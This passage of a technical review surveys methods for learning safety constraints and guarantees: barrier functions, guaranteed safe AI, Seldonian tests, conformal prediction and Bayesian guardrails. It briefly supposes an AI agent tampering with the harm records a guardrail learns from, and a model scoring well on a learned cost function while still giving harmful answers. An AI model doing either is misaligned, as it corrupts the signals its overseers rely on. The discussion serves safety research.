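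In a harder test, a seven-joint robot arm had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and carry it upright to a customer. Two human demonstrations in virtual reality were enough. The first candidate formula allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order, and required the cup to be upright only on reaching the customer. The second corrected the rule about the cup's angle, and the third also corrected the order. Each round took 30 minutes. The algorithm ignored a second cup and an irrelevant hand-over area, even though both demonstrations passed through that area.

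In one test, a quadrotor had to inspect three regions without hitting a building. With one demonstration, the algorithm could not tell the building from the regions and labelled one of the regions as the obstacle. With two demonstrations it learned the correct formula, and with four it also recovered the exact regions and the pilot's effort function.

### Control barrier functions

A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 100 km/h has not yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. A controller therefore has to avoid both violations and states from which a violation is inevitable.

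A control barrier function $h(x)$ gives each state $x$ a number. It is positive on states that the controller can keep safe and zero at their boundary. The controller's job is to stop $h$ from falling below zero. Suppose the system moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $\dot x$ is the state's rate of change and $u$ is the control input, such as steering or braking. Then $h$ is valid if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one available input satisfies

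$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. Far from the boundary, $h$ can fall quickly. At the boundary the right side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall.

For a robot that can change speed instantly, $h$ can be the distance to the wall in metres. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the robot may approach at up to 10 metres per second when 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second when 1 metre away, and it must stop at the wall. A car cannot change speed instantly, so its $h$ must also depend on speed and leave enough room to brake.

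Once $h$ is available, it can filter the inputs proposed by any other controller. At each moment, a small optimisation problem finds the input closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the inequality. The other controller can be designed for any task, so a barrier function is a natural way to keep a constraint separate from a reward.

### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

Finding a valid $h$ by hand is difficult for most systems. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one from an expert's recorded states $x_i$ and inputs $u_i$. They assume that the equations of motion are known, and they fit a function that meets three requirements:

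- At recorded states, $h(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$, except close to the edge of the recorded region.
- At points in a thin layer around the recorded region, $h(x_i) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$.
- At recorded states, the expert's own input satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin of $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$.

The algorithm itself generates the points in the layer, so obtaining them does not require a crash. The inequality needs only one suitable input at each state, and the expert's recorded inputs supply it.

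These requirements apply at a finite number of points, but the guarantee has to cover every point in between. This is where density and smoothness come in. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $h$, which is the fastest that $h$ can change per unit of distance, and suppose that every point in the layer is within $\varepsilon$ of a sample. Then at any point $x$ in the layer,

$$h(x) \;\le\; -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L\varepsilon,$$

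which is negative if $\varepsilon < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L$. Similar conditions cover the other two requirements. If they all hold, $h$ is a valid barrier function on the recorded region, and a controller that obeys it will keep the system there.

Robey and colleagues checked every condition in a two-dimensional example. Samples in the layer were about 0.033 apart and the margin was 0.3, so $h$ could change by no more than 9 per unit of distance. The barrier inequality had a margin of only 0.01, so the samples of expert behaviour had to be closer together.

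The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Covering a region 100 sample spacings wide takes about 10,000 samples in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Demonstrations help by showing which part of the space matters, but the requirement is still severe. The third condition also requires a bound on how fast a neural network's gradient can change, which is hard to obtain.

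Robey and colleagues relied on simulated flights for a six-dimensional problem with two aircraft. They trained one neural network on 400 flights by an automatic controller and another on flights by people using a web-based simulator. In tests, the aircraft started face to face on a collision course. Both networks steered them apart from every starting position, and kept them farther apart than a barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand.

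In this experiment, Robey and colleagues themselves specified the minimum distance between the aircraft and used it to generate the unsafe samples. The system therefore learned how to stay safe from the demonstrations, but its definition of safety was given in advance. Constraint inference addresses the problem of learning that definition, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines it with learning a barrier function.

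A further assumption is that the controller knows its exact state and equations of motion. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, relax this assumption by using approximate models of the motion and the sensors, with known bounds on their errors. They used this to control a simulated car from camera images. Their guarantee still depends on dense data and smooth functions, and also on the error bounds being correct.

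### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) aims to extend this kind of assurance from robots to advanced AI in general. The programme has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification in that world model. The verifier may produce a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

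For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would describe the car, other road users and the weather, combining parts written by experts with parts learned from data. While the car drives, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core rules.

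Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish a specification from a reward function. A specification can include temporal logic rules and counterfactual questions, which rewards usually cannot express. It must also be possible to satisfy a specification completely, after which an AI system gains nothing by optimizing further, as it always could with an unbounded reward.

They do not expect specifications to come from a single source. Engineers already write them by hand for aircraft controllers and medical devices, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises against it. One compromise is to write the overall rule in logic and let neural networks recognise the concepts in it, such as "pedestrian". The proof then depends on the networks recognising those concepts correctly.

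Dalrymple and colleagues are cautious about learned rewards, partly because inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous and partly because people cannot easily interpret the learned function. As an alternative, they cite Vazquez-Chanlatte's work on learning specifications from data. Writing specifications in temporal logic makes them easier to interpret, but the coffee example shows that the data may not determine a unique formula either.

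Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help draft specifications by proposing rules, criticising them, and generating cases in which two candidate rules disagree. Such cases are especially useful for a human reviewer, who may find a concrete case easier to judge than a formula. The British research agency ARIA included AI assistants for writing and reviewing specifications in its plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led. These are proposals, and the reviewer would still have to notice when a well-formed rule is the wrong one.

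### What a proof covers

A proof applies to the real world only if the world model and the specification are right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and the speaker would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state.

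In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

The specification can fail in the same way. If the coffee robot had learned its formula from the first map alone, a verifier could have proved that the robot always followed that formula. The robot might still have gone to the goal without fetching the coffee first.

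Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should include its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee should weaken accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps gives a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the system satisfies the specification. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but 37% if it is one in a thousand. The guarantee then accounts for errors in the model, but someone has to estimate $\epsilon$, and that estimate is open to the same doubts as the model.

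Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though writing them down doesn't make them true. They also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But people may not be able to audit a model that works for an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this tension for models of human behaviour, and suggest verifying the system against a range of things that people might do instead of predicting what they will do.

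*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agent would measure how much the two differ and correct deviations as it learned. This would help with errors the agent can detect, but less with a danger it has never encountered.

Another objection in the talk *Provably Safe AI* is that neural networks are far too large to verify directly. The speaker suggests extracting the algorithm that a network has learned and verifying that instead. In a toy example, researchers turned a network that adds numbers into ordinary code and proved that the code works for all numbers, including those absent from the training data. Unlike addition, however, most tasks that people give to neural networks have no exact specification.

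Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. He also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since reached that level, so writing the proof is becoming the easier part of the problem.

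Another participant replied that it matters what is being proved. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a description of every system it might affect. Synthetic DNA raises the same difficulty. A machine could provably refuse to make sequences on a list of known pathogens, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would take biological knowledge that nobody has. Omohundro answered that he was focused on protecting infrastructure, including software, cryptography and hardware, against attacks by AI.

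ARIA has moved in a similar direction. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical settings. In late 2025 it shifted its focus from its planned machine-learning work to tools for modelling and verification, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it made the change because AI was advancing quickly and results come sooner in information technology. In cybersecurity and microelectronics, people also design most of the system they need to model, so the critics' objection is weaker there than in biology or on a public road.

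## Statistical guarantees for constraints learned from samples

Proving that a car or a robot is safe requires an accurate model of the world, which often nobody has. Statistical guarantees rely instead on samples, such as recorded trips or test runs, and have a small chance of being wrong. They usually take the form "safe with probability at least $1-\delta$", where the probability is over the random sampling of the data. If a hundred engineers each gathered their own data and followed the same procedure with $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at most five of them to end up with an unsafe system, and none of them could tell from their own data whether theirs was unsafe.

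The definition of "safe" often includes a second probability, separate from the confidence level. Suppose an engineer calls a car safe if it breaks a rule on fewer than 1% of trips, and she concludes with 95% confidence that her car is safe. There is a 5% chance that her sample was misleading, and even if it wasn't, the car may still break the rule on almost one trip in a hundred.

It also matters what the guarantee is about. Suppose a car learns from safe drivers how much distance to keep from the car in front. An engineer might want to know any of the following:

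- The learned constraint is nearly right, for example 19 metres when the true limit is 20.
- The car rarely violates the constraint.
- The car rarely causes harm.

CoCoRL's $\varepsilon$-safety theorem and the guarantees for barrier functions are about constraint violations, so they don't cover dangers that the designer's measurements or definition of "unsafe" left out. For example, a car that keeps the correct distance can still hit a cyclist. A car can also almost always keep to a learned minimum distance that is too short to be safe.

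### Counting clean trials

The simplest guarantee comes from testing a finished system. If it violates a constraint on a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is below $\delta$, a clean record would be surprising, so we can rule out that value of $p$. The values that remain satisfy

$$p \;\le\; 1-\delta^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

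For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. After 300 clean trials, the violation rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 300 days for a fleet of a thousand cars each making ten trips a day. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use and the system does not change afterwards. It also fails if a developer tests many systems and keeps the one with the best record. A policy that violates the constraint on 1% of trips has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. If a developer tests a hundred such policies, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. The developer can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of policies, which raises the number of violation-free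 trials required from 300 to about 760. Machine learning compares far more than a hundred candidates, so most of the methods below address this selection problem.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a class of algorithms named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. They start from the observation that someone who uses machine learning can usually recognise bad behaviour but has no idea which settings of a neural network would produce it. A Seldonian algorithm lets the user define a measure of unwanted behaviour, $g$, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. If $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns from the data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

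$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithms in the paper do this as follows:

1. The user supplies $g$ and chooses $\delta$.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test.
4. It uses the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's $g$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

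The algorithm may compare thousands of candidates in step 3, but it tests only one of them on the held-out data, so the selection problem doesn't arise. The problem returns if the user gets "no solution found", changes something and tries again with the same held-out data.

One way to compute the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measurements between 0 and 1. The true average exceeds the observed average over $m$ samples by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Suppose the user tolerates an average cost of 0.05 per trip and sets $\delta = 0.05$. With 1,000 held-out trips, the margin is 0.039, so the candidate passes only if its observed average is below about 0.011. With 100 trips, the margin is 0.122, so the algorithm would reject even a candidate with no observed costs.

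Student's t-test gives a smaller margin, but it assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is worst when accidents are rare. If none of the held-out trips contains an accident, the measurements don't vary, so the margin is zero and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the accident rate.

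*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges that an algorithm satisfies the definition even if it always returns "no solution found". That output is useful when there is already an acceptable system to fall back on, such as a patient's current treatment.

The main test used a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. Using a detailed simulator of human metabolism, Thomas and colleagues asked the Seldonian algorithm for a new calculator that would not make low blood sugar more common than the existing one did. They compared it with a standard learning algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar. The standard algorithm often proposed calculators that made low blood sugar more common, but the Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials,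 and it could improve on the existing calculator with one to five months of data.

The failure rate was probably below 1.5%, by the bound for clean trials, since all 200 trials succeeded. The comparison doesn't quite show that constraints work better than rewards, because the standard algorithm had no held-out test. A developer could apply the same test to a policy trained on a single reward, but she would still need to define the behaviour to test for separately, because the penalty inside the reward doesn't set a limit.

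A second experiment predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a page by the research group. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the user's limit of 0.05. Here the user wrote the limit as an equation, whereas in the diabetes problem the user would only need to label past days as acceptable or not. In both cases the user defines undesirable behaviour, and Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

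### Conformal prediction and the scenario approach

Conformal prediction uses ranks instead of averages. Suppose an observer has stopped a robot 19 times because it was about to do something dangerous, and each stop has a score for how unusual the robot's state was. If the next dangerous state comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 95% chance of not being the highest. An alarm that goes off for every score up to the highest of the first 19 will therefore catch the next dangerous state with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

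In general, to miss at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of dangerous states, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $N$ scores, with

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Since $k$ can't be larger than $N$, the guaranteed miss rate can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$, which is 3.8% with 25 stops.

Feldman and colleagues use conformal prediction to turn an observer's stops into an unsafe region. The score is a state's distance to the nearest recorded stop, so the region contains every state within some distance $r$ of a stop. Conformal methods usually set aside separate data to calculate the threshold, here $r$, which is wasteful when there are only a couple of dozen examples. They prove that with nearest-neighbour distances, $r$ can be calculated from the same stops that define the region.

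The guarantee is about the share of dangerous runs that the region catches. It places no limit on false alarms, so a region that covered the whole room would satisfy it. It is an average over all the sets of stops the observer might have recorded, so a particular set may do worse. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the same calculation to a robot handling a bottle, using recorded spills to set the level of risk at which a backup controller takes over.

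The scenario approach, which comes from control theory, chooses a limit that fits every sample and then bounds how often new samples will break it. Suppose a car's speed limit for a bend is the highest speed in $N$ safe trips. This limit would exclude more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of safe trips only if all $N$ recorded speeds fell outside the fastest $\epsilon$, which has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)^N$. This is the formula for clean trials again, so about 300 trips are enough for $\epsilon = 1\%$ at 95% confidence. If the limit has $d$ adjustable numbers instead of one, and choosing them is a convex problem, the probability is at most

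$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With ten adjustable numbers, the requirement rises to almost 1,600 trips. The formula doesn't apply to a neural network, because the problem is no longer convex. Even where the formula applies, the guarantee only limits how much safe behaviour the car will wrongly reject. Safe trips alone can't show how many unsafe speeds the learned speed limit allows.

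### Keeping a distribution over constraints

Bayesian constraint inference starts with a prior probability for each possible constraint and updates it with every demonstration. In the earlier example with three routes, the expert takes a detour with probability 0.213 if cell X is allowed, and for certain if it is forbidden. Suppose the learner begins by thinking there is a 10% chance that X is forbidden. After one detour, Bayes' rule raises this to

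$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.213} \approx 34\%.$$

The probability that X is forbidden is 34% after one detour, 71% after two, and 92% after three. A maximum-likelihood method would forbid X after the first detour and treat the question as settled. A Bayesian learner can avoid X for now, because a 34% chance of breaking a serious rule is too high, and still ask for a demonstration that would resolve the uncertainty. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, lists both uses and adds that the Bayesian method works with fragments of trajectories and with imperfect experts.

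Calculating the whole distribution over constraints is impractical when there are many possible constraints, so the usual approach is to draw samples from it. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, each step either switches one constraint on or off or changes the size of its penalty. The algorithm always keeps a change that explains the human rankings better, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. It returns only the most probable constraint and discards the uncertainty. Other methods return the average constraint. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise this in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because the average may well be looser than the true constraint.

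CA-ICRL lets the user choose a confidence level $\lambda$ and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It estimates what fraction of people would judge a trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each expert demonstration and adds up the evidence that it is safe or unsafe. These totals define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a fraction. CA-ICRL then uses a low value from this distribution instead of the average. At 90% confidence, the true fraction has a 90% chance of exceeding this value.

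For example, if the evidence amounts to four safe examples and no unsafe ones, the average estimate is 0.83 but the cautious one is 0.63. With 49 safe examples, the two estimates are 0.98 and 0.955. The constraint therefore starts out strict and relaxes as demonstrations accumulate. To check whether there are enough demonstrations, the user can set a minimum reward. If the best policy under the cautious constraint falls short of it, she needs more demonstrations or must accept a lower confidence level.

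Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots and two highway tasks, with 50 runs of each. At a confidence level of 70%, its violation rate during training fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where CA-ICRL still did better than the four comparison methods. They then trained a two-legged robot, Blocked Walker, at 80% confidence with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate fell below 20% each time, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. In another test, with 150 demonstrations and confidence levels from 30% to 90%, higher confidence meant fewer violations and less reward.

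These results are encouraging, but they don't confirm the confidence levels. A 70% confidence level leaves a 30% chance that the learned constraint is too loose. This is different from a violation rate below 30%, because a policy trained on a constraint that is too loose might violate the true one on every run, or never. The confidence level also comes from a trained network, and no theorem shows that "70%" is right 70% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues checked the network's probabilities against 500 labelled trajectories and found them more accurate than those of VICRL, the earlier Bayesian method, on four robots and about as accurate on the pendulum. They acknowledge as a limitation that there is still no way to guarantee that the policy will not violate the true constraints.

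### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to harm. They want a guardrail that checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks it if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which one. Each theory gives a probability that the action is harmful.

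Averaging the theories' predictions is risky, because the correct theory may be in a minority. Trusting the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but there is usually some theory under which any action is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the most pessimistic prediction among theories that are still plausible given the data. They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory $i$ is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If $\tau^*$ is the correct theory and $I^\alpha$ is the set of plausible ones, the bound is

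$$P(\text{harm}\mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{i\in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm}\mid \tau_i).$$

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the chance of harm under them is 0.1%, 5% and 60%, respectively. The probability-weighted average chance of harm is 1.7%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the least probable theory is excluded and the bound is 5%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, all three are included and the bound is 60%.

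With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all actions at all times, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the correct theory. The proof works because data generated by the correct theory rarely lowers that theory's probability by much. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that far, it always stays above $\alpha$. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the correct theory is then always in the plausible set, and the maximum over that set is at least as high as the correct theory's prediction.

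The correct theory must therefore be among the guardrail's candidate theories, with a prior probability above zero. This is a strong assumption about the real world. The more theories there are, the smaller their priors have to be. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for very improbable theories. For independent samples from a fixed distribution, a simpler bound uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. This bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't show how much is enough.

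Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent seeks high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked almost nothing and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it sometimes did slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the theories. The theorem is sound, but the values of $\alpha$ at which it applies made the agent nearly useless in this experiment.

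A limit on the risk of each action also lets the total risk build up, as errors in a world model do. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

An agent could also tamper with the records of harm that the guardrail learns from. Suppose one theory says an action is harmful when someone gets hurt, and another says it is harmful when someone records an injury. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them. The plausible set would contain both, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real injuries also counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would be evidence for the theory about recorded injuries.

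### Distribution shift and optimised policies

All guarantees based on samples depend on the future resembling the data. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that when conditions change, the probability guaranteed by a conformal method falls by at most $\rho$, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. If winter changes these probabilities by up to 3 percentage points, a 95% guarantee becomes a 92% guarantee.

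That is tolerable for a warning system, but not when the aim is a very low rate of harm. Under the same theorem, a system with a failure rate of one in a million in summer could have a rate as high as 3% in winter. Three million clean trials in summer would not help, because the uncertainty about winter is much larger than the uncertainty from sampling.

Some methods can account for a distribution shift that is roughly known in advance. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian algorithm for changes in the mix of demographic groups. The user gives the new proportions, or a range for each, and the safety test computes its bound for the new population. Bengio and colleagues allow the data to change over time in any way, as long as the guardrail's candidate theories include the correct one, which must also describe the change.

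A policy can also cause the shift. Feldman and colleagues use their unsafe region to steer the robot away from danger, which made a quadcopter's controller safer in flight tests. But their guarantee covers the original controller's mistakes. Once the robot avoids those, its remaining mistakes will be different, and the region may not contain them.

Optimisation makes this worse, because an optimiser looks for the best option the learned constraint allows, and some of the best-looking options are allowed by mistake. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) report in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that standard methods for optimising under learned constraints often violate the true constraints for this reason. They use conformal prediction to add a safety margin to the learned constraint, and in their experiments the solutions met the target rate for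 satisfying the true constraint.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe enough, records of its violations, and a new policy $\pi$ that is expected to earn higher reward. The records can be reweighted to estimate the new policy's risk. For example, if the new policy overtakes four times as often as the old one, each recorded overtaking manoeuvre counts four times. But choosing the most aggressive policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable tends to select policies whose risk the records understate by chance.

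Their solution is to limit how far the new policy can depart from the old one. The combined policy chooses action $a$ in situation $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

If the old policy overtakes 1% of the time, the new one 20% and $\beta = 5$, the combined policy's figure for overtaking is 5% before rescaling. A manoeuvre that the old policy never makes remains forbidden, so the new policy can't exploit a gap where there is no data. The algorithm starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one worst-case trial, would exceed the user's limit.

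The theorem accounts for the choice of $\beta$. If violations count as 1 and the user's limit $\alpha$ is at most one half, the expected violation rate is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much $\beta$ would change if one record were different. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem assumes exact weights for the records, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

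One experiment trained a small language model to propose sequences in a synthetic version of molecule design, where many sequences are unusable. The share of unusable proposals soon rose above 80% without any control, but stayed near the chosen limit with it. Fairly loose limits, above 60%, led to slightly better designs than no limit because the model wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee holds on average across situations, so it may not hold in a particular one, and it requires the situations themselves to stay the same.

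It also requires accurate records of violations. If a learned cost function supplies them, the guarantee depends on that function's accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) relies on such a function and adds a Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF. The method trains the language model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on held-out prompts. In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, it never returned an unsafe model. By the bound for trials with no failures, this just about supports a failure rate below 10%, although the trials resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

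In this method, "unsafe" means that the average score from the learned cost function is too high. The same function supplies the training penalty and the test scores, so a language model that gave harmful answers with low scores would pass, however many prompts the test contained. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers to 100 new prompts, and it rated their model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This is some evidence that the model was not only exploiting the cost function, but the $1-\delta$ guarantee doesn't cover GPT-4's ratings or harm itself. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay the same after release, but Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

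## The case for learning a reward function instead

Most of the constraint inference methods described so far keep the constraint separate from the reward throughout training. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this separation makes training harder for no benefit. They add a learned penalty to the known reward, fit the penalty with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and report results at least as good as ICRL's.

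They share the aim of ICRL researchers and give the example of a power grid, where human operators and automatic controllers already make safe decisions but not always efficient ones. The operators may never have written down the safety practices they follow, and a system that imitated them would copy their inefficiency. The goal is to extract only the constraints from the operators' records, then train a controller that respects those constraints and performs better.

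### From three nested problems to two

ICRL solves three problems, one inside another. The innermost trains a policy $\pi$ for a given cost function $c$ and multiplier $\lambda$. The middle one adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy satisfies the constraint, and the outermost adjusts $c$ until the policy matches the expert $\pi_E$. This is the game that Kim, Swamy and colleagues used for learning from several tasks, here with only one:

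$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)$$

Errors spread between the levels because a badly trained policy gives a misleading signal for adjusting $\lambda$, and a bad $\lambda$ gives one for adjusting $c$.

Hugessen and colleagues point out that $c$ and $\lambda$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. Suppose the class of candidate cost functions is closed under positive scaling, meaning that if it contains $c$, it also contains $2c$, $10c$ and every other positive multiple. Choosing $c$ and then multiplying it by $\lambda$ achieves nothing that choosing $\lambda c$ in the first place would not. Their theorem states that the problem then has the same value as

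$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\; J_{r-c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-c}(\pi).$$

The three-level problem and this one can each do at least as well as the other, because the three-level problem can set $\lambda = 1$ and this one already has every $\lambda c$ among its candidates.

The remaining problem is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known in advance. The learner looks for a penalty $c$ under which no policy has a higher return than the expert's. A second part of the theorem shows that when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features, with no restriction on the weights, any solution to the ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constrained one.

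The condition on scaling matters because many ICRL methods break it. Anwar and colleagues' network gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver could earn 10 on the short road and 5 on the long one, and the closed stretch of the short road takes one step. The largest possible cost reduces the short road's value only to 9, so the cost alone can't explain why the driver takes the long road. ICRL solves this by multiplying the cost by $\lambda$ and raising $\lambda$ above 5. A cost with no upper bound wouldn't need a multiplier, because it could grow past 5 itself.

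Kim, Swamy and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires a bounded class of constraints, so it doesn't apply when the class is closed under scaling, which allows costs of any size. Hugessen and colleagues reply that large neural networks usually fall outside the guarantee anyway.

The theorem covers how to learn a constraint, not how to use one. Szepesvári's two-state example showed that an agent that maximises $r - \lambda c$ can break the constraint even when $\lambda$ is exactly right. But Hugessen and colleagues don't require this use of the penalty. They say that the learned function is the same as ICRL's up to a constant factor, so a designer can use it as the cost function in a CMDP and let the algorithm find a new multiplier for the new task.

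In their survey of ICRL, Liu and colleagues agree that the simplification makes training more stable, but they doubt that the cost $c$ is easy to recover from the penalty $\lambda c$. Doing so requires the optimal $\lambda$, and finding it amounts to solving the original constrained problem. This objection matters little for a hard constraint, because a cost of zero stays zero after any rescaling. For a soft constraint, the threshold has to be rescaled along with the cost. If the expert used her whole allowance, her average penalty gives the rescaled threshold, so the designer doesn't need to know $\lambda$. If she stayed well within the limit, the constraint did not affect her behaviour, and neither method could have learned it.

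### Tests on five simulated robots

The training loop is the same as ICRL's, except that the policy maximises the known reward minus the current penalty, with no multiplier to adjust.

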